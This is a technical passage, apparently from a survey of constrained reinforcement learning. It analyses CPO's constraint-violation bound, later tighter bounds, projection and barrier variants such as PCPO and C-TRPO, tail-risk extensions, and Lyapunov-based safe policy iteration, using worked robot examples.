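ε_C is not known in advance, and it may not be possible to determine it from the data afterwards, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy rarely or never visited. For example, a walking robot might spend one step in 10,000 in an awkward posture where one move always causes a fall. The old policy chose that move 1% of the time, and the new policy always chooses it. The KL divergence in that posture is about 4.6, but this adds less than 0.0005 to the average, so the change fits within δ = 0.01. Yet ε_C is now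 about 1, and the formula allows 1,400 extra falls. The true increase is about 0.01 falls if the robot gets into the posture no more often than before.

### What the bound is good for

The bound still justifies the surrogate, because it shows that a learner can predict a new policy's cost from the old policy's data and that the prediction becomes exact as the two policies approach each other. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise uses TRPO's bound to justify maximising a surrogate while limiting the divergence when training language models.

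If no state's action probabilities shift by more than α in total variation, ε_C is at most 2α times the largest cost advantage of any single action. Step 2 then bounds the error by 4α²γε_max/(1−γ)², where ε_max is that largest advantage. *Muesli* (2021) derives the same expression for reward and credits it to TRPO. Because α is squared, halving the change in the policy cuts this bound to a quarter. In the stumbling example, halving the change means the new policy takes fast steps 12.35% of the time instead of 14.7%, and the surrogate's actual error also falls to a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.04.

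As long as the policy changes little at every state, a smaller trust region reduces the overshoot faster than √δ, because ε_C shrinks too. CPO's formula doesn't show this because ε_C appears in it as a separate quantity.

### Tighter bounds since 2017

Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, pointed out that the old bounds do not justify discount factors such as 0.99 and 0.995, although TRPO and its variants perform best when γ is close to 1. They replaced one factor of 1/(1−γ) with an ergodicity coefficient, τ₁, which measures how long a difference in the current state goes on affecting later states. Written for the cost return as defined here, their bound on the error is

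(2γ ε_C τ₁/(1−γ)) × the average of D_TV

They also proved that τ₁ is the smallest factor for which this kind of bound on the shift in states holds. It never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the new bound is at least as tight as the old one. In the stumbling example, the robot recovers in one step, so τ₁ is 0.87 instead of 100, and the bound on the error falls from 36 to 0.31. The true error is 0.16.

τ₁ is hard to find for a real system because it depends on the new policy and on dynamics the learner does not know. Dai and Gluzman give an upper bound of 2ℓ/(1 − γ + γ^ℓ m). Here ℓ is a number of steps and m is a fraction such that, ℓ steps after any state, the probability of being in each state is at least m times its probability at the start of a training run. With m = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 43 if ℓ is 10, but over 1,000 if ℓ is 100, which is too large to be useful. The proof also assumes finitely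 many states, and *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these bounds are not valid for infinite state spaces.

Replacing ε_C in step 1 with half the span of g also improves the bound. The span is the gap between the largest and smallest values, and the replacement is valid because the shifts in state probability sum to zero. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* uses the same idea for its mixture updates, with the span of the advantage. If the new policy raises cost by the same amount in every state, the span is zero and it makes no difference which states the policy visits. In the stumbling example, half the span is half of ε_C, and combining it with τ₁ gives exactly the true error of 0.16.

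*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound for language models, where an episode is one response of T tokens. The classical bound on the error grows with T². For a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 10⁻⁴ at each token, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1. One of the paper's new bounds is 2T√(δD), where δ is the largest divergence at any token and D is the expected total over the response. With D = 0.01, this bound is 8.2. A version that uses total variation gives 4.1 if the total variation is smaller than Pinsker's inequality allows. Both are hundreds of times tighter than the classical bound, but still too large to rule anything out in this example.

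Li and colleagues also proved that a small average divergence does not guarantee a small maximum divergence, because a context that almost never occurs can have a large divergence and barely affect the average. CPO's trust region has the same weakness, as in the example of the awkward posture.

Some later bounds extend the theorem more than they tighten it:

- Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, covered generalized advantage estimation, a common way to estimate advantages that blends short and long looks ahead through a parameter λ. In their bound, the factor multiplying D_TV is 2γ̃(γλ(|S|−1)+1)/((1−γ̃)(1−γλ)), where |S| is the number of states and γ̃ = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). Setting λ = 0 gives back CPO's bound. At the typical values λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, and with the other error terms equal, the overall bound is looser than CPO's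 once there are more than 21 states.
- Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, kept CPO's constant but replaced δ with a smaller value, δ − βD_φ. The term D_φ grows as a policy uses up its remaining margin below the limit, and β sets how much that counts. As β grows, the bound approaches a guarantee that the new policy costs no more than the old one.

### What the guarantee leaves open

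CPO's theorem allows some constraint violation, even with perfect data. In the limit of infinite samples, the cautious update guarantees constraint satisfaction but the update with a fixed trust region does not, although Milosevic and colleagues write that CPO has this guarantee. Suppose a robot falls only if it takes two risky steps in a row, and it takes each with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting, it falls with probability 0.01. If the new policy raises both step probabilities to 0.147, the surrogate estimate of the probability of falling is 0.0194, but the true probability is 0.0216. If the constraint limit is 0.0194, the exact update could produce this policy and exceed the limit by 11%.

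The theorem assumes that the current cost return and the advantages are known, so it leaves out the errors that come from estimating them from data. Tangri and Calliess (2026) acknowledge the same omission for their extension of CPO in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

CPO's bound on each update does not cap the violation that accumulates over training. Milosevic and colleagues measure this as cost regret, the sum over all updates of the amount by which each policy exceeds the cost limit. CPO's formula bounds each term, so the bound on the sum grows with the number of updates. At γ = 0.9 and ε_C = 0.1, each policy may exceed the limit by up to 1.27, so the total over 1,000 updates may reach 1,270. Each policy also runs for many episodes before the next update. In the humanoid experiment of Achiam and colleagues, each policy ran for at least 50 episodes, because a batch had 50,000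 steps and an episode had at most 1,000.

The guarantee also doesn't cover single episodes, because it concerns only the average cost. Tangri and Calliess extended CPO to constrain the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability for any distribution with a given mean and variance. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. At that mean, Cantelli's inequality shows that at most 10% of episodes exceed a limit of 25 only if the standard deviation is 5 or less. The extended method would therefore reject this policy, even though exactly 10% of its episodes exceed the limit.

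This caution leaves a smaller set of allowed policies. The worst-case bound on violating the new constraint also contains the factor √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², so it loosens in the same way as γ approaches 1. In tests on three simulated tasks, only this method reliably kept the probability of a costly episode within its limit during training.

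## How CPO computes its step, and later changes to the trust region

CPO's violation bound assumes that the learner solves each update exactly. With a neural network this takes too much computation, so the algorithm solves a simpler problem built from one batch of data, checks the answer, and shortens the step if the check fails. With these approximations, parts of the guarantee no longer hold, and most later trust-region methods try to recover some of them.

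### The approximate problem

Let x be the change that an update makes to the parameters of the policy network. Achiam and colleagues choose x to

maximise gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the reward surrogate, and b is the gradient of the cost surrogate, including its factor 1/(1−γ). The scalar c is J_C(π_k) − d, so it is negative when the current policy's cost is below the limit d. H, the Fisher information matrix, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence.

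CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost around the current policy. It approximates the KL divergence to second order because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so a linear approximation would be zero everywhere and would not limit the step. The resulting trust region is an ellipsoid in which parameters that strongly affect the action probabilities can move less. For example, if H, the Hessian of the KL divergence, has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first parameter can move only half as far as the second.

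### Solving for the step

The problem may have thousands of unknowns, but it has only two constraints. Attach a multiplier ν to the cost constraint and another, λ, to the trust region. Setting the gradient of the resulting Lagrangian to zero gives

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ

The step follows the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient. H⁻¹ adjusts it to the shape of the trust region, and λ sets its length. Substituting this x back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem, which is to choose λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0 to minimise

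(q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ

where q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. (Achiam and colleagues write this as a maximisation and print λδ/2 instead of λδ, which would fit a trust region with half the δ.) With several cost limits, the dual has one ν for each. With a single limit there is an explicit solution, and when both constraints bind it is

λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s

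Suppose there are two parameters, with H the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.2. Increasing either parameter raises the reward, but only increasing the first raises the cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141). If c = −0.05, that step would exceed the limit by 0.091. The formulas give λ = 5.16 and ν = 0.74, so the step is (0.05, 0.194). This increases the first parameter as far as the cost limit allows, and the second as far as the trust region then allows.

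| c | Step | ν | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost minus the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0 | +0.283 | −0.059 |
| −0.05 | (0.050, 0.194) | 0.74 | +0.244 | 0 |
| 0.10 | (−0.100, 0.173) | 1.58 | +0.073 | 0 |
| 0.15 | (−0.150, 0.132) | 2.13 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (−0.200, 0) | none (recovery step) | −0.200 | +0.050 |

In the last row, the first parameter would have to fall by 0.25 to meet the limit, but the trust region allows only 0.2. No step satisfies both constraints, so CPO takes the recovery step

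x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

This lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward. In the example, it leaves a violation of 0.05. If the prediction is right, the next update is an ordinary step of (−0.05, 0.194).

An infeasible policy doesn't always need a recovery step. At c = 0.10 and c = 0.15, the ordinary update brings the predicted cost back to the limit. As c approaches 0.2, the ordinary step approaches (−0.2, 0), which is the same as the recovery step. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as the limit of the ordinary steps when the overlap between the two constraints shrinks to a point.

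CPO computes ν, the weight on cost, from scratch at each update. The weight can therefore go from 0 to 2.13 in a single update, which avoids the delay that makes Lagrangian methods overshoot. CPO violates constraints mainly because of errors in its predictions.

### Inverting H and checking the step

Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables and 10 action variables, using a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The network has about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. CPO avoids building this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which iteratively approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. Each iteration requires only the product of H and one vector, which software can compute directly from the network. Stopping after a few iterations saves time but leaves some error in both results. Even so, *CSPO* lists the amount of computation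 involving H⁻¹ as the drawback of second-order trust-region methods.

A backtracking line search then checks the step given by the formulas. It computes the KL divergence and the cost surrogate for the proposed policy without the linear and quadratic approximations. If either exceeds its limit, the search shortens the step by a fixed factor and checks again.

The stumbling robot example used for the violation bound also shows why the line search's check matters. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of a fast step, and a proposed change to it raises the share of fast steps from 10% to 14.7%. Under the linear approximation, the new share is 13.95% and the new cost return is 12.25. The surrogate, which uses the actual new probabilities, gives a cost return of 12.86, and the true value is 12.70. With a limit of 12.3, the change would satisfy the approximate constraint, but the line search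 would reject it. Reducing the change to 80% of its size lowers the surrogate to 11.99, which is within the limit.

### Where the theorem's conditions fail

The line search removes most of the error from linearising, but it cannot check the true cost return. Four differences remain between the algorithm and the update that the theorem describes:

- **Linearised cost.** The proposed direction comes from a straight-line approximation. Shortening the step can bring the surrogate back within the limit, but it doesn't find the direction that the exact problem would have chosen. The solution may therefore give up reward, and the reward guarantee no longer strictly applies.
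- **Sampled gradients.** The learner estimates g, b and H from one batch. If the true cost gradient in the two-parameter example were (0.95, 0.3) instead of (1, 0), the step (0.05, 0.194) would raise the cost by 0.106, about twice the margin. The line search uses the same batch and the same cost advantages, so it can repeat the error instead of catching it.
- **Estimated cost return.** The number c is an average over the episodes in the batch. For Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, with its rare but costly episodes, an average over 50 episodes is typically off by about 4. If CPO holds the estimate exactly at the limit, and errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of its policies will be over the limit.
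- **An infeasible start.** For recovery steps, a corollary by Tangri and Calliess guarantees only that the new cost return exceeds the old one by at most √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)². Even with exact quantities, a recovery step can therefore raise the cost.

Shrinking δ reduces the first difference, and larger batches reduce the second and third. Both changes mean the learner runs more episodes for the same improvement.

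### Cost shaping as a safety margin

Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin because of these errors. Instead of the original cost C, the algorithm constrains a larger one:

C⁺(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) + Δ(s, a, s′), with Δ ≥ 0

Since C⁺ is never below C, a policy that keeps the expected total of C⁺ within d also keeps the expected total of C within d. In the experiments, an unsafe state costs 1 and Δ is the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A second model, updated at every iteration, learns to predict this probability.

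The margin is the expected discounted total of Δ. At γ = 0.995, the paper's setting, an average Δ of 0.02 per step gives a margin of 4. If the limit is 10, the original cost return must stay at or below 6. Lowering the limit to 6 would give the same margin, but shaping puts the extra cost on the risky states. A robot near the edge of the safe area already incurs some cost, so the learner receives a signal before the first violation. This also helps with the gradient, because a cost that is almost always zero gives the learner little to learn from.

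No theorem connects the size of Δ to the overshoot that CPO allows. The margin depends on how well the learned model predicts danger, and it may be smallest in unfamiliar states, where the model's training data contains few accidents. In the paper's tests, shaping generally brought the true cost closer to its limit. The tests on one task, Point-Gather, omitted shaping because the episodes were short.

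### Projecting back to the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost. It then projects the result onto the constraint, which means moving to the closest policy that meets the linearised limit. In the notation used above, the update is

x = x₀ − max(0, (bᵀx₀ + c)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b

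where x₀ = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g is the TRPO step. The matrix L defines what "closest" means. Setting L = H measures distance by KL divergence, and setting L to the identity measures it directly in the parameters.

The two versions coincide in the worked example, where H is the identity. With c = −0.05, PCPO starts from (0.141, 0.141) and moves straight back to (0.05, 0.141). CPO's step was (0.05, 0.194), which has the same predicted cost but a larger predicted reward gain (0.244 against 0.191), because PCPO used part of its trust region on movement that it then reversed.

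Projection has an advantage when the policy is infeasible. With c = 0.25, PCPO moves to (−0.25, 0.141), which reaches the predicted limit in one update and keeps some of the progress on reward. It needs no separate recovery step, but it ends up outside the trust region, with a KL divergence of about twice δ. Yang and colleagues account for this in their second theorem, which replaces δ in the violation bound with δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b) for an infeasible start. The guarantee for the update therefore weakens as the policy gets further over the limit. In this example, the bound is 1.6 times as large as from a feasible start.

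When PCPO with KL projection starts from a feasible policy, it has the same violation bound as CPO, and the bound omits the same estimation errors. With sampled data, the update satisfies only a linearised estimate of the limit, and PCPO has no line search to check the surrogate. It would therefore accept the stumbling robot's step, whose surrogate cost of 12.86 exceeds the limit of 12.3. A small δ limits this error but doesn't remove it.

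Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks with safety limits and two traffic tasks with fairness limits. On average, it had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the methods they compared it with. Later tests support the safety result more than the reward result. Milosevic and colleagues found that PCPO was among the more conservative methods, with low violations during training and a lower return than the leading algorithms. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that PCPO reduced the rate of costs more than any other method on a simulated drone task, but its reward rose slowly and unstably.

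### A trust region that closes at the limit

Milosevic and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot partly to noisy cost estimates and partly to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit. The first row of the table above is an example: at c = −0.20, CPO takes the same step as an algorithm with no cost limit. Their alternative, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies:

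D_C = D̄_KL + β D_φ

The last term, which also appears in the paper's violation bound, compares how far each policy's cost return is below the limit. As the new policy's cost return approaches the limit, D_φ grows without bound, so a trust region of any finite size contains only feasible policies. If a learner started from a feasible policy and could carry out this update exactly, it would never violate the constraint, whereas CPO can exceed the limit even with an exact update.

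To calculate D_φ, however, the learner would have to know the new policy's cost return before running it. C-TRPO therefore uses an estimate. Let m be the current policy's margin below the limit and A the predicted rise in cost. With the function that the experiments used, φ(x) = x log x, the estimated term is

A + (m − A) log((m − A)/m)

The estimate is zero when A = 0 and equals m at the limit, where A = m. The exact term is infinite there, and the two terms differ because the implementation also swaps the order of the policies in the divergence. The method sets the estimate to infinity beyond the limit. But because the estimate is finite at the limit itself, a policy predicted to land exactly on the limit can be inside the trust region if βm is less than δ, with no allowance for error in the prediction. A logarithmic barrier, φ(x) = −log x, would still grow without bound at the limit, but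 Milosevic and colleagues chose the other function because it performed better in their experiments.

To compute a step, C-TRPO uses the quadratic approximation of this divergence, which adds (β/m)bbᵀ to H. In the worked example with m = 0.05 and β = 1, the first diagonal entry of H rises from 1 to 21. C-TRPO's step is (0.009, 0.195), compared with CPO's (0.05, 0.194). C-TRPO's step uses less than a fifth of the margin, and its predicted reward gain is about a sixth smaller than CPO's. As the margin shrinks, C-TRPO's steps become more nearly parallel to the limit.

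C-TRPO can still leave the feasible set when its estimates are wrong. It then takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost return falls below a fraction of the limit, which was 80% in the experiments. With a limit of 25, the cost return would have to fall below 20 before C-TRPO resumed optimizing reward. This rule stops the policy from crossing back and forth over the limit, and the estimated divergence is also more reliable when the cost return is some distance below it.

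The proof that training stays safe applies to a continuous version of the algorithm, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, and requires a parametrisation that can represent every policy. Tables of action probabilities can do this, but a typical neural network can't. Under the same assumptions, the algorithm converges to the best feasible policy. Milosevic and colleagues left the analysis of finite samples to later work. The implemented algorithm, which the proof doesn't cover, checks that the predicted cost doesn't exceed the limit, as CPO's line search also does, and tends to stay further from the limit than CPO does.

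That tendency did reduce violations in experiments comparing C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO's final policies met the cost limit, unlike CPO's, and their return was competitive with the best. C-TRPO's cost regret (total violation over training) was clearly lower than that of the other high-return methods and about the same as PCPO's. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower cost regret but earned less reward because it stayed well below the limit.

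Removing either the new divergence or the 80% rule made violations worse, so the reshaped trust region accounts for only part of the improvement. The return began to fall when β went above 1, partly because estimates of D_φ are noisier than estimates of the KL divergence.

### Limiting single steps and single episodes

A tighter trust region still limits only the average cost. Two other methods kept the trust region and changed the quantity under the limit.

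The first, ASCPO, limits the highest cost of any single step in an episode. Zhao and colleagues turn this maximum into a sum, because the existing bounds apply to sums. They add the highest cost so far to the state and count only increases above it. Step costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 give increases of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum, 0.7. The method then requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w

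where the mean and variance are those of an episode's highest step cost, and w is the limit. If the variance is V, at most a share 1/(k²V + 1) of episodes can exceed the left side. With k = 10, this share is about 1% when V = 1 but 50% when V = 0.01. The stated confidence uses the smallest variance that any policy can have. In a task where some policy never incurs a cost, that variance is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, although the policy itself is perfectly safe.

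The main theorem states that each new policy keeps the highest step cost within w with the chosen probability. To prove it, Zhao and colleagues derive the bound for discounted costs and then let the discount factor γ approach 1. But one error term contains (γ − γ^h)/(1−γ)², where h is a number of steps. For h above 1, this term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the proof doesn't establish the bound for undiscounted costs.

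The implementation also departs from the theorem by treating two terms of the bound as tunable settings and replacing a maximum over states with an average. The maximum was replaced because estimates of it from data were unstable. With these changes, the left side of the constraint is no longer a proven upper bound, even without sampling error. The constraint still creates an incentive to reduce the variance as well as the mean.

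ASCPO's experimental results were still strong. Zhao and colleagues ran 19 tasks with seven simulated robots and set the cost limit to zero for every safe method. On the four low-dimensional tasks they present in detail, ASCPO brought the average episode cost close to zero, while CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods stayed above it. ASCPO also had the highest overall score among the 12 algorithms, but that score is less informative. It averages three ratios, and two of them divide by the method's own cost, so a cost near zero can dominate the result.

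The other is the extension of CPO by Tangri and Calliess, renamed Canary in a September 2026 revision. To keep the probability of an episode cost above ℓ within a threshold ε, it applies Cantelli's inequality to the mean μ and variance σ² of the episode cost and requires

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ

The method adds the running total of costs, y, to the state so that CPO's surrogate can handle the variance. Each new cost c increases the square of the total by (y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc. These increases sum to the squared episode cost, so the learner can estimate the expected squared cost as it would an ordinary cost return.

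Counting the episodes that exceed ℓ would be simpler, but the estimate is poor when the threshold ε is small. If a policy exceeds ℓ in 2% of its episodes, a batch of 50 contains one such episode on average, and about 36% of batches contain none, so the learner gets no information from those batches about how to avoid exceeding ℓ. An estimate based on the mean and variance uses every episode. Tangri and Calliess proved that, under several regularity assumptions, the relative error of their estimate stays bounded as ε shrinks, as long as costs occur in a good share of episodes. This advantage disappears if costs are rare.

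If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean cost within ℓ, the recovery update only lowers the mean. If the mean can meet its limit but the Cantelli condition can't also be met, the recovery update keeps the mean within ℓ and gets as close to the Cantelli condition as possible. Neither the recovery updates nor the ordinary update guarantees that the probability of a costly episode stays within ε.

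The experiments used a threshold of 2% and 30 random seeds on three tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, navigation around hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. For comparison, they included CPO with a constraint on the share of costly episodes, and a version of CPO that limits CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. Each cell gives the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, the share of runs that met the 2% threshold, and the reward:

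| Task | Cantelli CPO | CPO | CVaR version of CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (ℓ = 150) | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 3.8% / 0% / 123 |
| PointGoal (ℓ = 100) | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 |
| IcyLake (ℓ = 5.5) | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |

Cantelli CPO had the lowest share of high-cost episodes on every task, but also the lowest reward of the three. On PointGoal, the CVaR version met the threshold in as many runs and had a higher average reward, although that average was uncertain. These figures exclude the first half of training.

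On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run of Cantelli CPO settled at a policy that violated the Cantelli condition. Most of those policies still kept costly episodes below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and the actual distributions were less extreme. With sampled data, the practical protection came from this slack rather than from the theorem. In a separate test on IcyLake, the measured share of costly episodes was between a quarter and half of the threshold. The slack made up for errors in the update but reduced reward somewhat.

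## What is proved about Lyapunov functions for a cost limit

CPO predicts a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, so its bound has to allow for the new policy visiting different ones. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the new policy to meet a condition at every state. If there are finitely many states and the learner knows how the environment behaves, every policy that meets the condition stays within the cost limit, however much it differs from the previous one. But the reward can stop improving well short of the best value that the limit allows.

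### The condition and its proof

The simplest way to turn a limit on total cost into a limit at each state is to divide it by the number of steps. With a limit of 10 and episodes of up to 200 steps, the expected cost of the next step could be at most 0.05 in every state. Any policy that meets this condition is feasible. But a robot that has to pass once through a doorway where it has a 10% chance of a bump, which costs 1, could not meet the condition, even if the doorway were the only danger in the episode. Chow and colleagues replace the fixed allowance with a function L(s), which can be high where danger lies ahead and low elsewhere.

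Let the cost C(s) depend only on the state. For a policy π, the Bellman operator T_π turns L into the current cost plus the discounted average of L at the next state:

(T_π L)(s) = C(s) + γ E[ L(s′) ], with a from π and s′ from P(·|s,a)

Given a feasible baseline policy π_B, L is a Lyapunov function if it is never negative and

(T_{π_B} L)(s) ≤ L(s) at every state s, and L(s_0) ≤ d

L(s) is an allowance for the cost from state s onward. At every state, it must be at least the current cost plus the expected discounted allowance at the next state.

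The new policy π must meet the same condition with the same L, so that T_π L ≤ L at every state. Raising L anywhere can never lower T_π L, so applying T_π to both sides preserves the inequality and gives T_π(T_π L) ≤ T_π L ≤ L. After n applications,

E[ Σ_{t<n} γ^t C(s_t) ] + γ^n E[ L(s_n) ] ≤ L(s)

where the trajectory starts at s and follows π. The second term is never negative and shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is V_C^π(s) ≤ L(s) at every state, and at the start state J_C(π) ≤ L(s_0) ≤ d.

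### Spending the unused budget

The baseline's own cost value, V_C^{π_B}, is already a Lyapunov function, but it rules out any policy that raises the expected future cost at any state. To leave more room, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0:

L(s) = E[ Σ γ^t (C(s_t) + ε(s_t)) ], following π_B from s

The baseline then meets the condition with exactly ε(s) to spare at each state, and a new policy may use up that slack:

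γ ( E_π[L(s′)] − E_{π_B}[L(s′)] ) ≤ ε(s)

Let n(s) be the discounted number of visits that the baseline makes to s, on average. The requirement L(s_0) ≤ d becomes

Σ_s n(s) ε(s) ≤ d − J_C(π_B)

The right side is the unused budget. Of all the auxiliary costs that satisfy this inequality, Chow and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum Σ_s ε(s), which is a linear programme. Slack uses up the least budget where the baseline rarely goes, so the solution puts all of it at the least-visited state:

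ε(s) = (d − J_C(π_B)) / n(s) at that state, and 0 everywhere else

(If the baseline never visits some state, the programme has no finite solution.)

They also give a constant version, which spreads the slack evenly. The visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so

ε = (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B))

With γ = 0.9, a limit of 10 and a baseline cost return of 6, this allows 0.4 of extra cost per step, whose discounted sum is the unused budget of 4. Without discounting, the learner divides the unused budget by the baseline's average episode length, or by the maximum length if the average is hard to compute. The same budget gives 0.1 per step if the learner divides by an average of 40 steps, and 0.02 if it divides by a maximum of 200.

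With a constant ε, the condition reduces to a limit on the cost advantage at every state:

E[ A_C^{π_B}(s,a) ] ≤ ε, with a from π

The performance difference identity gives a second proof of feasibility. If the average cost advantage is at most ε at every state, the cost return rises by at most ε/(1−γ), whichever states the new policy visits. This bound equals the unused budget.

Chow and colleagues maximise the sum of ε because they expect a larger ε to allow more policies. This is true when ε is constant, but it can fail when ε varies between states. In the stumbling robot example used earlier, with γ = 0.99, the baseline takes fast steps 10% of the time and has a cost return of 9.01, against a limit of 12.3. Because the baseline makes about 91 discounted visits to the steady state and 9 to the stumbling state, the linear programme puts all the slack at the stumbling state, where the robot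 has no choice to make. At the steady state ε is zero, so the robot cannot take fast steps more often than the baseline does. A constant ε would be 0.033 at both states and would let the robot take fast steps up to 13.7% of the time.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Two algorithms repeat this construction, using each new policy as the next baseline. Safe policy iteration starts from a feasible policy and repeats three steps:

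1. Calculate the baseline's cost value, then ε and L.
2. Calculate the baseline's reward value at every state.
3. At each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise the expected reward plus the discounted reward value of the next state, subject to the Lyapunov condition.

Step 3 solves a small linear programme at each state, and the solution needs to mix at most two actions. If fast steps earn the stumbling robot more reward, safe policy iteration with a constant ε produces successive policies with cost returns of 9.01, 11.91, 12.25 and 12.29. These all stay below the limit of 12.3, and each update closes about 88% of the remaining gap.

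Chow and colleagues proved three properties of this algorithm:

- **Consistent feasibility.** If the current policy is feasible, so is the next. The baseline itself meets the condition, so step 3 always has a solution, and the Bellman argument shows that this solution is feasible.
- **Monotone improvement.** The reward value never falls at any state. The baseline is one of the options in step 3, so the new choice is at least as good for one step, and repeating the argument extends this to the whole future. An exact CPO update with a fixed trust region can lower the reward.
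- **Convergence.** The policies settle down if the learner adds small terms that give each optimisation problem a unique solution.

Safe value iteration keeps an estimate of each action's reward value and improves it one step at a time, instead of calculating the value in full. At each step it considers only policies that the Lyapunov condition allows, then rebuilds L around the best of them. Chow and colleagues proved consistent feasibility and convergence for this algorithm, but not monotone improvement. Because the reward estimates are still changing, the policy that ranks highest may earn less than the previous one. Errors in these estimates don't affect feasibility, which depends only on the cost calculation.

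### Why improvement can stall

The slack ε is proportional to the gap between the cost limit and the baseline policy's cost, so it is zero at every state when the baseline reaches the limit. A new policy may then not raise the cost from any state, even if it lowers the cost from another state by the same amount or more.

For example, suppose that a delivery robot passes two crossings on each trip. At each one it can wait or hurry, and hurrying has an expected cost of 1. Hurrying earns a reward of 10 at the first crossing but only 2 at the second. The limit is 1, there is no discounting, and the baseline waits at both crossings. The best feasible policy hurries at the first crossing and waits at the second. The result after one update depends on where the learner puts the slack:

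| Slack at first / second crossing | Chance of hurrying at first / second | Cost return | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 100% / 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 (constant version) | 50% / 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 0 / 1 | 0% / 100% | 1 | 2 |

All three policies use the whole budget, so ε is now zero and none of them can change further. In the second and third rows, the robot would have to hurry more at the first crossing and less at the second. The condition allows only the second change, which the algorithm never makes because on its own it would lower the reward. A limit on the average cost advantage, like CPO's, would allow both changes together. The first and third rows are equivalent in the linear programme because the robot visits both crossings equally often.

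Chow and colleagues showed that some auxiliary cost makes L equal to the best policy's own cost value, but calculating this auxiliary cost requires knowing the best policy. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) makes the same point. The ideal auxiliary cost can be negative. With the third row's policy as the baseline, it would be +1 at the first crossing and −1 at the second, which would allow the exchange. The algorithms use only non-negative values, because a negative value would make the baseline fail its own condition.

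### When the theory promises an optimal policy

Chow and colleagues proved that the allowed policies include an optimal one, π*, if the baseline is already close enough to it. An appendix to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* gives the discounted form of this requirement. Its first part amounts to

D_TV(π*‖π_B)[s] ≤ (1−γ)² (d − J_C(π_B)) / (2C_max) at every state

where C_max is the largest cost of a single step. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 10, a baseline cost return of 6 and C_max = 2, the right side is 0.01. The optimal policy could differ from the baseline by at most one percentage point of probability at any state. The second part of the requirement is stricter still in some problems. If some policy can incur the largest cost at every step from some state, only a baseline that is already optimal meets it.

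Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check, because it involves the distance to a policy that the learner hasn't found. A short calculation shows that it is also very restrictive. Changing the choice at one state can alter the discounted future cost by at most C_max/(1−γ). By the performance difference identity, a policy within the permitted distance can therefore raise the cost return by at most half the baseline's unused budget. If the optimal policy uses the whole budget, the requirement can be met only when the baseline has no unused budget, which makes the permitted distance zero. If some optimal policy leaves part of the budget unused, the limit doesn't reduce the achievable reward, and the learner could have ignored it. In any problem where the limit matters, the theorem therefore covers only a baseline that is already optimal.

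This weakens the argument for rebuilding L around each new policy, which is that the set of allowed policies will include an optimal one once the baseline gets close enough. Chow and colleagues say that neither algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, although both often came close in their tests.

### What holds at every state, and what does not

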